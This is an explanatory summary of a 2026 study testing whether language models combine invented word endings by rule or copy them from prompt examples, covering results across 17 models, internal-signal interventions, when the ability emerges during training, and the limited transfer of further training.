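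Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying an example and applying a rule give different answers. Each prompt assigns made-up endings to four words. "Small" might become "-il", "big" "-or", "one" "-um" and "many" "-nak". The prompt then shows three of the four possible combinations on invented nouns, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the fourth on a new noun, "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings from the most similar example gives "wug-or-um".

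The endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have stored them. The right answer requires combining two pairs, and the prompt never shows the result. Of the 17 models tested, eight clearly preferred the right answer, six clearly preferred an answer copied from the prompt, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly.

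The models that copied weren't simply ignoring the question. Yang and colleagues replaced the internal signal for "many" or "one" with the signal for the other word. When the new signal called for a combination that the models could retrieve from the prompt, all of them tended to switch to it. When it called for the one combination that the prompt left out, which they would have had to build, the Pythia models rarely produced it.

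The abilities also appeared at different times during training. OLMo-2-7B could retrieve each ending and reproduce the combinations in the prompt hundreds of billions of tokens before it favoured the missing combination. It began to choose the right form more often than chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and to write it without a list of choices after about 3.6 trillion. A checkpoint from in between would do well on a test of pairs and fail one that required combining two of them.

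Further training could close the gap, but the gains didn't carry over widely. Yang and colleagues further trained a small model on documents containing definitions of endings, followed by questions about them. The model learned to produce missing combinations, even when the questions covered only combinations already shown in the documents. Similar training brought larger models no general improvement on other tests of combining rules. In a separate experiment, exercises in using newly defined terms raised a model's accuracy with made-up labels by up to 17.6 points but did not change its performance on the missing endings.
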